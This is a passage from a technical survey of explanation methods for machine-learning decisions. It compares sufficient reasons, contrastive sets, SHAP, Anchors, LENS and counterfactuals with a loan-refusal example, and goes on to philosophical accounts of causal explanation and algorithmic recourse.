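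The duality can also expose mistakes. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model predicts that someone will skip a text if it is long, or if it is a follow-up by an unknown author. For a short text on a new thread by a known author, the model predicts "read". Ignatiev and colleagues call {short, new thread} the only sufficient reason. If it were, making the text a follow-up would be enough to reverse the prediction, but it isn't, because the author is known. They missed a second sufficient reason, {short, known author}. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem, but it shows that a reason is easy to overlook even with four features.

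According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature is in at least one sufficient reason exactly when it is in at least one contrastive set. Such features are called *relevant*. All three features of the loan model are relevant to the refusal. Home ownership is not relevant, even in a population where exactly the home owners have guarantors, because a sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that no real person has. A feature is either relevant or not, but the lists of sufficient reasons and contrastive sets give more detail. For example, the missing guarantor is in every sufficient reason, so changing it alone is enough to reverse the refusal.

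The duality also means that every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive set. This may no longer hold when the definitions use average outputs instead of guarantees. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing it keeps the average output close to the prediction, and necessary if freeing it brings the average output close to the baseline. A set can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature if the tolerance for "close" is small enough and at least one of the two sets still meets its definition whatever features we add to it.

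### What exact explanations cost

We can find one sufficient reason by starting with all the applicant's values, dropping them one at a time, and putting a value back if the rest no longer guarantee the output. Dropping our applicant's record first leaves {no guarantor, low income}, while dropping income first leaves the other reason. Each step requires a check over all possible values of the dropped features, and how hard this check is depends on the model.

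In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and "NP-hard" means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

| Model | Any sufficient reason | Sufficient reason with the fewest features | Contrastive set with the fewest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast | NP-hard | fast |
| Ensemble with a fixed number of trees | fast in theory | NP-hard | fast in theory |
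| Neural network | hard | a level above NP-hard | NP-hard |

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarises the results for single trees and networks, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives those for ensembles. The ensemble results are little help for a random forest with hundreds of trees, because the exponent in the polynomial can grow with the number of trees.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that we can quickly find all the contrastive sets for a decision tree with yes-or-no features. We follow each path to the opposite output, list the features on which the case differs from the path, and keep the minimal lists. LORE gets its counterfactual rules from its local trees in much the same way. However, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that the corresponding problems are intractable for rule sets and rule lists. This isn't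 a problem for a list of three rules, but it means that a readable format doesn't guarantee that exact explanations are easy to compute.

For neural networks, the usual method takes a program that proves properties of the network and runs it once for each feature. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested VeriX, a tool of this kind, on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Its running time rose steeply as the images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simplified versions of the network where possible, which cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) loosens the requirements for an explanation, which makes the computation much faster and the explanations less than 3% larger. *FAME* (2026) argues that practical use also requires graphics processors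 and less exact proof methods. The networks in these studies are tiny by current standards, so exact explanations of the largest models remain far off.

The duality lets us find the smallest sufficient reason by finding contrastive sets and then calculating their smallest hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this is often quicker than searching for it directly.

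### Sufficiency and necessity as probabilities

An explanation that holds in 95% of cases may be good enough when a guarantee is too expensive. Watson and colleagues therefore define sufficiency and necessity as probabilities over a chosen population. For a condition *c* and an output *y*:

- *Probability of sufficiency*, PS(*c*, *y*), is the probability that the model gives *y* when *c* holds.
- *Probability of necessity*, PN(*c*, *y*), is the probability that *c* holds when the model gives *y*.

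The table applies both to refusals by the loan model. The necessity figures are the same in populations A and B.

| Condition | Sufficiency in A | Sufficiency in B | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guarantor | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| low income | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| no guarantor and low income | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| no guarantor and no clean record | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| either of the two sufficient reasons | 1 | 1 | 1 |

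Each sufficient reason accounts for two thirds of refusals, and together they account for all of them. Two thirds of refused applicants have a low income, but "necessity" in this sense doesn't imply that a higher income would have helped all of those applicants, and it would not have helped our applicant.

Watson and colleagues then prove three propositions that place the three forms of explanation in this framework, for models with two possible outputs:

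- The SHAP payoff of a set of features is the sufficiency of the applicant's values for those features. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution to sufficiency.
- The precision of an anchor is the sufficiency of its conditions.
- A counterfactual is the cheapest change whose sufficiency for the *other* output reaches a threshold.

The loan example confirms the link between SHAP and Anchors. In population A, the expected output for applicants with no guarantor is 0.25, so their probability of refusal is 0.75, which is also the precision of the rule "no guarantor". The other payoffs and precisions match in the same way. Anchors uses these numbers to find a short condition whose precision passes a threshold, while SHAP averages the differences between payoffs.

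The unification is partly a matter of notation, since the methods still differ in their choice of population, candidate conditions and order of preference. But it makes these choices explicit, and it leads to a new method, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency). The user supplies a population, candidate conditions, an order of preference among them and a sufficiency threshold. LENS estimates the sufficiency of the candidates, starting with the preferred ones, and accepts each one that meets the threshold unless it has already accepted a preferable one. It also reports the necessity of all the accepted conditions together.

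In population A, with a threshold of 0.95, LENS would return both sufficient reasons with a joint necessity of 1, so the applicant would know that the list was complete. In population B, with a threshold of 0.85, it would return "low income" and "no clean record", each with a sufficiency of 0.9. Their joint necessity is also 1, so the necessity score doesn't reveal that both reasons omit the guarantor. LENS is thus as vulnerable as Anchors to a low threshold and a lopsided population.

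### LENS against SHAP, Anchors and DiCE

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 cases from the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam dataset. For each size from one to nine features, they measured the sufficiency of SHAP's highest-ranked features and of the LENS subset. The LENS subsets were more sufficient at every size. LENS chooses subsets by their sufficiency, so it was bound to do well on this measure. Still, the result shows that we can't assemble a good rule by taking SHAP's top features. In population B, SHAP's top two features are income and record, which have a joint sufficiency of 0.9, while pairing the guarantor with either of them would give 1.

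The LENS paper compared the two methods on 100 German credit cases with a required precision of 0.9. Anchors' rules fell short in 14% of cases, while LENS always met the threshold. This is weak evidence against Anchors, because its default settings allow a 10% chance of missing the threshold, and 14 misses in 100 could easily be bad luck. A clearer advantage of LENS is that it returns several explanations. For one negative film review, Anchors returned a rule with six of the seven words that remained after preprocessing, while LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough to get the negative prediction. However, the methods replace the other words differently, so these results are not strictly comparable.

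The comparison of LENS with DiCE used 50 people from the Adult income dataset. LENS found smaller changes for the vast majority, and DiCE found no undominated option that LENS had missed. The larger changes from DiCE are expected, because it is designed to accept them in exchange for more variety. The methods also define variety differently. DiCE may return "aged 91 and retired" and "aged 44 and a teacher" as two counterfactuals, while LENS treats both as changes to age and occupation and reports the smallest such change.

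These results depend on enumerating every subset of the features, which is practical only when there are few features. Watson and colleagues consider this limit a virtue because people can't use long explanations anyway. They recommend grouping raw inputs into a few meaningful parts, and they divided each email into about ten, such as the sender and the subject line. Limiting the size of the subsets would also help, since twenty features have over a million subsets but only 1,350 with one to three members. However, an image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, few of which would mean anything to a reader.

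### The same scores for different decisions

Most models calculate a score and then compare it with a threshold to make a decision. An example from *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, by Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, shows why the most important feature for the score may be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the score is

*A* + *B* + 10*AC* + 10*BC*

and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. When all three features equal 1, the score is 22. With zero as the reference value for every feature, the Shapley values are 6 for *A*, 6 for *B* and 10 for *C*. But *C* can never change the decision. If *A* or *B* is present, the score is already high enough, and if both are absent, *C* adds nothing.

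Explaining the decision instead of the score solves this problem by reducing the value of *C* to 0. Another problem remains, which the table shows for a case where *A* and *B* are both 1.

| Decision is "yes" if | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets | Shapley values of *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of *A* and *B* is 1 | {*A*}, {*B*} | {*A*, *B*} | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| both *A* and *B* are 1 | {*A*, *B*} | {*A*}, {*B*} | 0.5 and 0.5 |

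The sufficient reasons of one model are the contrastive sets of the other, but the two models have identical Shapley values. A reader who sees only these values can't tell whether changing one feature is enough to reverse the decision. The corrected scores that Létoffé and colleagues propose don't distinguish the models either, since they are also 0.5 and 0.5 for both.

The same problem occurs with real loan data. In one experiment, a model trained on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, predicted default risk, and a simulated lender refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 23%. For one refused applicant, only the loan amount and the income could change. Changing either to the average for all loans would have reversed the decision, and each had a Shapley value of 0.5. When the permitted risk was lowered by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change to reverse the decision,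 but their Shapley values stayed the same.

Their counterfactuals also depend on a reference. Another applicant's loan was $16,122 above the average, and reducing it to the average reversed the refusal. When the reference was approved applicants with similar characteristics, the loan was only $123 too large, and the only explanation was an income $32,568 below what the lender would expect. The loan's investor and the applicant may reasonably prefer different references.

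SHAP's approximations can add noise when there are many features. One of the simulated systems used Facebook Likes to choose people for an advertisement aimed at over-50s. It chose a 34-year-old, and five runs of SHAP on that decision agreed on only one of the three most important pages, Paul McCartney's. A search for counterfactuals took a tenth of a second and found five Likes, and removing any one of them would have reversed the decision. The user's predicted probability was 42%, just above the cut-off of 41.1%, which helps explain why so many single Likes were decisive.

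In a third simulation, a charity chose whom to write to by multiplying the probability of a donation by its likely size, each predicted by a separate model. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the model of donation size, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the charity's decision to write. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame SHAP for such results, because it was not designed to explain decisions. That is fair, but it doesn't excuse a bank or charity that presents the scores as reasons for its decisions.

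### How far attributions and counterfactuals agree

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest on 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets. To test necessity, they let only one feature change and recorded how often a search found a counterfactual. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and recorded how much less often the search succeeded.

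On the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, while the features outside the top three almost always yielded a counterfactual. This comparison is lopsided because it compares one feature with 17. Sufficiency was near zero on both the German credit and the Adult income data, but the test is very demanding. Even the missing guarantor in our example would score zero, because a high income and a clean record would still reverse the refusal. The ranking was still informative, because higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity.

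Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changes across a set of them. Their poster for the paper gives an example in which a model outputs "yes" if 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5. Both features lie between 0 and 1, and both equal 1 in the case to explain. SHAP gives 0.69 to *x*₁ and 0.28 to *x*₂, while counting changes in DiCE's counterfactuals gives 1.00 and 0.98.

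Both results make sense. Lowering either feature far enough reverses the decision, so both appear in counterfactuals. But when the other feature is 1, half of all *x*₂ values keep the "yes", while only a ninth of *x*₁ values do. If values are spread evenly, an *x*₁ high enough for a "yes" is therefore rarer, so SHAP gives it more credit. Counting how often features appear in counterfactuals can also miss differences that matter. One of our applicant's two counterfactuals changes the guarantor and the other changes income and record, so all three features would get the same score, although only the guarantor is enough by itself.

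Agreement between the two kinds of score fell as the number of features grew. On the German credit data, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of SHAP or LIME was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. For a neural network that used 222 features to predict hospital admissions, even SHAP's and LIME's scores were almost uncorrelated. LIME's scores suggested that patients' symptoms mattered more than demographic features such as race and gender, while SHAP and DiCE indicated that demographic features could also change predictions, which an auditor using only LIME might have missed. These results date from 2020, but Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP shows a similar pattern.

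### What each form discards

The payoffs of all eight sets of features are enough to produce every explanation of our applicant's refusal. The sufficient reasons are the smallest sets for which approval has a probability of zero, and their minimal hitting sets are the contrastive sets. Each complete list can be derived from the other. Neither list gives the frequency of each feature value or an amount for a numerical feature. If a refusal depends on income, the contrastive set is just {income}, and the applicant still needs the counterfactual to learn that £45,000 would be enough.

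In practice, an applicant usually gets only one of the possible rules or counterfactuals. A single rule leaves out the other combinations of feature values that would also guarantee refusal, so an applicant who raises their income enough that the rule no longer applies may still be refused under another. A single counterfactual leaves out other changes that would lead to approval, one of which may be easier for this applicant.

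Shapley values include every relevant feature of the loan model, but they reduce the eight payoffs to three averages, so a reader can't tell from the scores which features work together. The scores do show how far each feature moves the prediction from what is normal in a population. Our applicant's sufficient reasons and contrastive sets, by contrast, are the same in populations A and B, so they don't show that lacking a guarantor is common in B and much less common in A.

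## What it takes to understand the cause of an output

An explanation can be true and still leave a loan applicant mistaken about why the model refused them. Someone has *causal understanding* of an output if they have true beliefs about which inputs made the model give this output rather than another, and can predict how changes to the inputs would affect the output. Their causal information is partial if they know at least one cause, and complete if they know every cause and don't mistake anything else for one. These definitions cover only how inputs affect the model's output, not how income and credit record affect each other in the applicant's life.

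In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed counterfactual methods that work with any model. They concluded that these methods cannot give people causal understanding because they are not based on a theory of causation, and warned that the explanations contain spurious correlations rather than causes and effects.

For methods that query the model directly, Chou and colleagues' warning conflates the causes of a model's output with causes in the world. They mention X-ray models that learned to detect a metal token that technicians use. The token affects the model's output even though it doesn't cause disease. If removing it from an image reversed the diagnosis, it would be correct to mention the token in a counterfactual explanation. Still, Chou and colleagues have a point, because nobody can certify an explanation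 as causal without first defining what a cause is.

### What counts as a cause

Much of this debate uses a definition from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or its probability) while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. An *intervention* sets X without affecting Y except through X. For a model, this means editing one feature of the application and running the model again. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) finds that such edits meet Woodward's four conditions for an intervention, apart from a doubt about the word "cause", discussed below.

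If we give our loan applicant a guarantor and change nothing else, the model approves the loan, so the missing guarantor is a cause of the refusal. Home ownership is not a cause, because changing it alone never changes the decision.

Income is less straightforward because Woodward's definition only requires the other variables to stay fixed "at some value". For a person with a clean record and no guarantor, raising the income turns a refusal into an approval, so income is a cause of loan decisions in general. But our applicant's record is not clean, and raising the income alone doesn't change the refusal. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, fixes the other variables at their actual values, which makes sense for finding what caused this particular refusal. Woodward's wording is better for an auditor who wants to know whether a feature ever affects the model's output.

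A counterfactual can be true without being causal. In Baron's example, if you had not written the letter "a", you would not have written the word "party", but writing the letter does not cause you to write the word. The philosopher David Lewis tried to exclude such cases from his theory of causation, partly by considering only independent events, but Baron reports that philosophers generally find the theory inadequate. The choice of theory matters less for explaining a model's output than for explaining events in the world, because we can set each of the model's inputs directly and observe the result.

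### Baron's argument

Baron uses Woodward's definition to answer Chou and colleagues. The argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. To understand why a model gave an output, a person needs a true belief about at least one of its causes.
2. A feature is a cause of the output, rather than some alternative, if changing that feature alone could have given the alternative.
3. Several features can together count as one variable, and therefore as one cause, if changing them together could have given the alternative.
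4. Every counterfactual explanation names a feature or group of features whose change would have given the alternative.
5. Counterfactual methods return only the closest changes, but some features may reverse the output only at more distant values.
6. From 2, 3 and 4, counterfactual explanations always give some true causal information, which is what premise 1 requires.
7. From 5, they cannot guarantee that the information is complete.

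Premise 3 is important because counterfactuals that change a single feature are rare, and some have to change more than twenty. Baron calls a feature *part of a cause* if it is a cause only together with other features.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Adding both a guarantor and a home reverses our applicant's refusal, so home ownership would be part of a cause even though the model ignores it. We can fix this by counting a group only if undoing any of its changes brings back the refusal. For yes-or-no features, these minimal groups are the contrastive sets of the previous section. Baron's sample list of causes contains no groups with unnecessary features, so this is probably the intended meaning.

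The closest counterfactual always passes this stricter test. If one of its changes were unnecessary, undoing that change would produce an even closer counterfactual. Requiring closeness therefore makes the list of causes incomplete but keeps false causes out of it. Methods that only approximate the closest change, or give up some closeness for variety, can list false causes unless they remove unnecessary changes afterwards.

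The contrastive sets for our applicant's refusal are {guarantor} and {income, record}. The missing guarantor is therefore a cause on its own, and income and record are parts of the only other cause. If we measure distance by the number of changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the guarantor. This explanation is true, but the applicant doesn't learn from it that income and record also played a part.

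### What the nearest change can hide

In one of Baron's examples, a bank refuses a loan to Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000, has savings of 20,000 and owes 200,000. The closest changes that would have got her the loan are an extra 4,000 of income, an extra 4,000 of savings, or being six years younger. Paying off the whole debt might also have worked. If so, the debt was also a cause of the refusal, but it is missing from the list because paying it off is too large a change to count among the closest.

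Another applicant, Alex, suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. Suppose Alex is right, but the bank has deliberately chosen a distance measure that makes any change of race larger than any change to income, savings or debt. The search will always find some other change first, so race will never appear in an explanation. Every counterfactual the bank sends is true, and testing it on the model would confirm that.

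Alex also needs to know whether race was part of a cause. Changing race alone might not reverse the refusal, even though changing race and income together would. To decide whether to contest the decision, Alex needs a guarantee that the bank has included both kinds of causal information.

Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists. To produce the first, the lender tries all possible values of each feature and group of features, and records which features or groups can reverse the output. Our applicant's list would read: "The missing guarantor was a cause on its own. Your income and your record together were another cause. There were no other causes." This list helps people understand and contest the decision. The second list contains ordinary counterfactuals, chosen because they are close and feasible, and helps people decide what to do next. A lender could also use the method for the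 first list before deploying a model, to check whether race is a cause of the decision for any possible applicant.

Baron leaves open whether computing the first list is practical. The method as described tests every way of dividing the features into variables. This is more work than necessary, because the effect of changing one group doesn't depend on how we divide the rest. Twenty features have about a million groups but roughly 52 trillion divisions. For decision trees with yes-or-no features, the fast algorithm for finding all contrastive sets already computes the list. Numerical features have too many values to try one by one, so a guarantee for them requires the slower proof methods. Baron now leads a funded University of Melbourne project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, to develop new ways of explaining AI decisions.

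Baron's handling of dependent features seems less satisfactory. Baron suggests treating two features that cannot vary independently as one variable, so that both count as partial causes. This works for a person's age and date of birth. But if we combined home ownership with having a guarantor because they always occur together in the data, home ownership would count as a partial cause of a decision it cannot affect. We do not need to combine them, because the model gives an output for someone with a guarantor and no home.

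### Why a counterfactual may need a rule

In 2022 Buijsman proposed a stricter standard, based on Woodward's definition of an explanation. To explain why Y has the value *y*, we need a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement of X's actual value. The generalisation must be at least approximately true, give *y* for the actual value of X, and correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value of X. For a model, the explanation is a rule that matches the model's output, within some margin, for the actual input and for at least one input with a different output.

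Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains only if it suggests such a rule. When a baseball breaks a window, "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" is a helpful explanation because it suggests that glass breaks above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a greater mass, the window would not have broken" may be just as true, since the ball would have dropped before reaching the window. But it explains very little to someone who doesn't know the law of gravity that connects the Earth's mass to the ball's fall.

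The sentence "with an income of £45,000 you would have been approved" similarly suggests an income threshold. But the reader has to guess the rule and may guess wrong. For example, in discussing Sara, Baron takes the list to mean that she was too young, but the listed change would make her even younger.

A complete list of causes doesn't determine the rule a model follows. Suppose a second model treats everyone as ours does, except that it refuses applicants who have both a guarantor and a high income. Our applicant's list of causes would be the same for both models. But if the applicant found a guarantor and also got a better-paid job, the first model would approve the application and the second would refuse it. Baron's list therefore gives the true beliefs that causal understanding requires, but the applicant needs a rule to predict the effect of further changes. Buijsman goes too far,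 though, in denying that a counterfactual alone explains anything, because the applicant still learns of a real cause.

A rule that covers only one outcome fails as an explanation for the opposite reason. If a child asks why a bird is a robin, "because it has a red breast" is an answer because it implies that birds without one are something else. A list of all known robins doesn't imply this. By this standard, the rule "no guarantor and low income, refuse" is not an explanation, even though it has no exceptions, because it doesn't cover any approvals. Decision trees nearly always qualify because they have other branches that lead to different outputs.

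Buijsman thinks LORE comes close, but it gives one rule for the actual output and separate counterfactual rules, so no single rule covers both outcomes. In his version of the clerk example, the rule refuses a loan at an income of 800 and the counterfactual grants it above 900, which leaves the incomes in between unexplained. This seems a minor fault, because both rules come from the same decision tree and presenting the relevant branches together would close the gap. The bigger problem, as we saw earlier, is that LORE's counterfactual rules often fail on the model itself.

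Attributions don't qualify, according to Buijsman, because they show which features matter but not how the output depends on them. They can still be useful for finding faults. For instance, a map of the important pixels showed that an image classifier recognised a fish called a tench by looking at human fingers. Anglers prize the fish, and most of the training photos showed someone holding one. (Buijsman also cites user studies in support of rules; a later section covers what people learn from each form.)

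### What makes one explanation deeper than another

Explanations that meet Woodward's standard can still differ in *explanatory depth*. Buijsman, drawing on Woodward and other philosophers, considers an explanation deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

One way to make an explanation cover more cases is *abstraction*. Suppose a pigeon has been trained to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. Similarly, an image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" is a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels, provided that the classifier also labels other mostly yellow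 pictures "banana".

But an explanation can be too abstract. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin, we could say it pecked because of "a red card or a tickle". This covers more cases, but the tickle has nothing to do with this one. Buijsman also asks for *specificity*, which rules out variables that are irrelevant to the case. If the loan model approves someone who has a guarantor and nothing else, "you had a guarantor" is better than "you had a guarantor, or a high income and a clean record".

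The *scope* of an explanation is the range of cases it covers, and a wide scope is of little use if the explanation is wrong about many of them. The table compares five things we could tell our refused applicant. A profile is one of the eight possible combinations of features.

| Statement | Profiles covered | Profiles it gets right | Covers both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guarantor you would have been approved | 2 | 2 | yes, but without a rule |
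| Anyone with no guarantor and a low income is refused | 2 | 2 | no |
| Among people with a low income, only those with a guarantor are approved | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Only people with a guarantor are approved | 8 | 7 | yes |
| Only people with a guarantor, or with a high income and a clean record, are approved | 8 | 8 | yes |

The last statement has the widest scope and no errors, but few real models have such a short and exact rule. The choice is usually between something like the third statement, which is exact but narrow, and the fourth, which is broad but sometimes wrong. Buijsman thinks that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one. A table of every possible input and output would describe its model perfectly, but it would explain little because it uses no abstraction.

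For Buijsman, an explanation's scope also includes the other models it applies to. A strong correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer in the training data explains both why one model relies on fingers and why a recruitment model rejects women for engineering jobs. This explanation is useful to developers because it indicates what to change in the data, but less useful to an applicant, who wants to know about one model's response to one application.

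### Shapley values under both tests

Sarpong and Commey distinguish attributions from causal effects. They write that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference distribution and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Marginal Shapley values partly escape this criticism because computing them involves setting the model's inputs, which is an intervention on the model. But, as Kumar and colleagues object, each score is still an average over many changes and doesn't identify any one of them.

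Baron's test requires distinguishing features that were causes on their own from those that were only parts of a cause. Shapley values don't show this difference. In the previous section, *A* and *B* had the same scores whether the model required both of them or only one. Each is a cause on its own if the model requires both, but only part of a cause if it requires just one.

A feature can also be a cause and still have a SHAP score of 0, as feature 1 does in Létoffé and colleagues' regression tree. Changing feature 1 alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, so it is a cause on its own if the foil is 1.5. Changing both features moves the output to −0.5, so feature 1 is part of a cause if the foil is −0.5.

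To apply Buijsman's test, we can try to read the scores as a rule that starts with the average output and adds the score of each feature we know. For our applicant in population A, the average is 0.625 and the guarantor's score is −0.458. Once we know that there is no guarantor, the rule therefore gives an expected output of 0.167, but the true figure is 0.25. Adding the income score gives 0.083, but the true figure is 0, since refusal is then certain. The sums are exact only when we know nothing about the applicant or everything. Even an exact sum would describe what to expect when a feature is unknown, while the applicant wants to know what the model would do if the feature were different.

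A better choice of reference cases can help. Watson (2021) argues in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* that explanations must be causal, pragmatic and severely tested. He combines Shapley values with counterfactuals by choosing reference cases that suit a person's preferences. In one example, Bert and Ernie have identical medical data and both want to lower their risk of diabetes, but the method gives them different scores because Bert doesn't want to cut down on carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to cut down on fat.

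In the extreme case, the reference is a single person. If we compare our applicant with someone who is identical except for having a guarantor, the guarantor scores −1 and the other features score 0. These scores identify exactly one intervention, but they contain the same information as the counterfactual about the guarantor. With a larger reference group, the scores are averages again.

### Simplifications and long lists

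Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that explanations have to be graspable as well as grounded in facts, and that these aims conflict. This responds to the objection that a simplified explanation cannot be a source of true beliefs because it is false in places. The full history of an output would include the model, the training data and the training process, which is too much for anyone to take in, so it would not work as an explanation. Leaving things out or idealising them makes an explanation easier to grasp but less faithful to the facts.

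Räz considers the danger greatest for people without expertise. A simplified account can mislead them if they don't know where it differs from the full one, but telling them every difference would overload them again, which the simplification was meant to avoid. An expert could explain to each person the differences that matter to them, though this takes far more work than sending everyone the same letter.

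In the loan example, "Only people with a guarantor are approved" is wrong only about people who qualify through their income and credit record. An applicant who can't repair their credit record isn't harmed by believing it. But an applicant who could soon have both the income and the record might waste months looking for a guarantor. A simplification is harmless if it gives the right answer for every change that the person might realistically make or want to challenge. The lender can check this by running the model on those changes.

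Complete lists of causes raise a similar difficulty. In the earlier example of a model that requires any ten of twenty features, the refusal of an applicant with none of them has 184,756 separate causes. Baron accepts that no one could take in such a list and suggests a searchable database. This would work well for Alex, who only needs to look up race. But a person can have access to a complete database without understanding the decision, and someone who doesn't know what to look for may miss the important entry.

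A rule is sometimes much better than a list of causes. "The model approves anyone with at least ten of these twenty features" replaces all 184,756 entries in the list without losing any information. The rule works because it uses the number of features a person has, which is a more abstract variable than the features themselves. For a model with no such rule, people have to choose between an incomplete list of causes and a rule with exceptions.

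### Does understanding need causes at all?

Baron assumes in his first premise that understanding an output requires knowing a cause. Buijsman now rejects this for models, although his 2022 account was causal. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, he argues that a model is a mathematical function and that software is an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it. Electrical charges in a chip cause other charges, but a function's output only depends on its inputs and, strictly speaking, isn't caused by them.

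Buijsman keeps interventions and counterfactuals, so this hardly affects the explanations. We still change an input and observe the output. As long as the computer has no faults, the program and the abstract function give the same result. Our applicant's refusal depends on the missing guarantor whether or not we call this dependence causal.

Without causes, however, Buijsman has to say why the inputs explain the output and not the other way around, since mathematical relations often work in both directions. A counterfactual search, for example, starts from the desired output and calculates an input. He answers that any computer running the model must process the input before it produces the output. Changing the input can change the decision, but overwriting the decision by hand doesn't change the application. This seems right, though it relies on causation in the machine to explain a direction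 that the function itself lacks.

Some explanations of models don't involve changing an input. Suppose more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's risk. Buijsman cites a theorem that any such test, except in special cases, has at least one of three problems: its estimates are too high or too low on average for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. The theorem explains why developers who fix one of these problems encounter another, but not why the test gave a particular woman a high score.

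Räz makes a related objection to the focus on inputs. A refused applicant might reasonably ask why the lender used this model rather than another, or why it trained the model on these data. We can't answer such questions by listing causes while treating the model as fixed, however complete the list is. This doesn't refute Baron's account, because we could treat the choice of model as another variable and intervene on it. But then the lender would have to disclose which other models it could have used.

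A different mistake is to treat the causes of an output as the model's reasons for it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining someone's reasons assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that we can answer questions about what justified their decision. Black-box models don't meet these conditions, so the paper recommends treating their explanations as causal. It warns that talk of reasons can create false expectations and perhaps lead people to rely too much on the model. Our applicant can learn from the model that the missing guarantor made the difference, but would have to ask the bank whether that is a good reason to refuse a loan.

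## From explaining the model to changing the outcome

"With an income of £45,000 you would have been approved" describes what the model would do with a different number in the income field. Wachter and colleagues compare such statements to reports of a belief, which can be accurate even when the belief is false and require no knowledge of causes in the world. But an applicant trying to earn £45,000 does need that knowledge, because a pay rise may also change their savings or spending. A true statement about the model can therefore be bad advice about *recourse*, the actions a person can take to get a better decision from the model.

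### One change leads to another

In a *structural causal model*, an equation calculates each variable's value from its direct causes and a *noise term* that stands for all other influences. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. To represent an action, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value, written, for example, as do(income = 85,000), and recalculate every variable that depends on it.

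Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with two variables. A lender approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If a single number changes, the applicant needs an income of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their income, so that

savings = 0.3 × income + noise

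We can then predict the effect of a pay rise in three steps:

1. Calculate the applicant's noise term. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, it is $2,500.
2. Set income to the new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate savings with the same noise term. They come to $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + $140,000, which is the required $225,000. Each extra dollar of income adds $1 directly and $1.50 through savings, so a $10,000 rise is enough, instead of the $25,000 in the counterfactual. However, the equation doesn't include the time it takes to save. Someone who gets the pay rise today won't have the extra $3,000 in the bank tomorrow.

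Side effects can also work against the applicant. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so an income of 1.5 would be enough if spending stayed the same. If the applicant spends half of any extra income, they need an income of 2. If spending rises at least as fast as income, no pay rise is enough, although the counterfactual that the model would approve an income of 1.5 with unchanged spending is still true.

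### From the nearest point to the cheapest action

The usual search finds the altered input closest to the applicant's. Karimi and colleagues search for an action instead, and minimise

cost of the action, provided that the model approves the features that result from it

The cost includes only the applicant's own actions, not their effects. In the loan example, a pay rise changes both income and savings, but only obtaining the pay rise counts towards the cost. The usual search recommends adding $5,000 to savings, which has about twice the cost by this measure.

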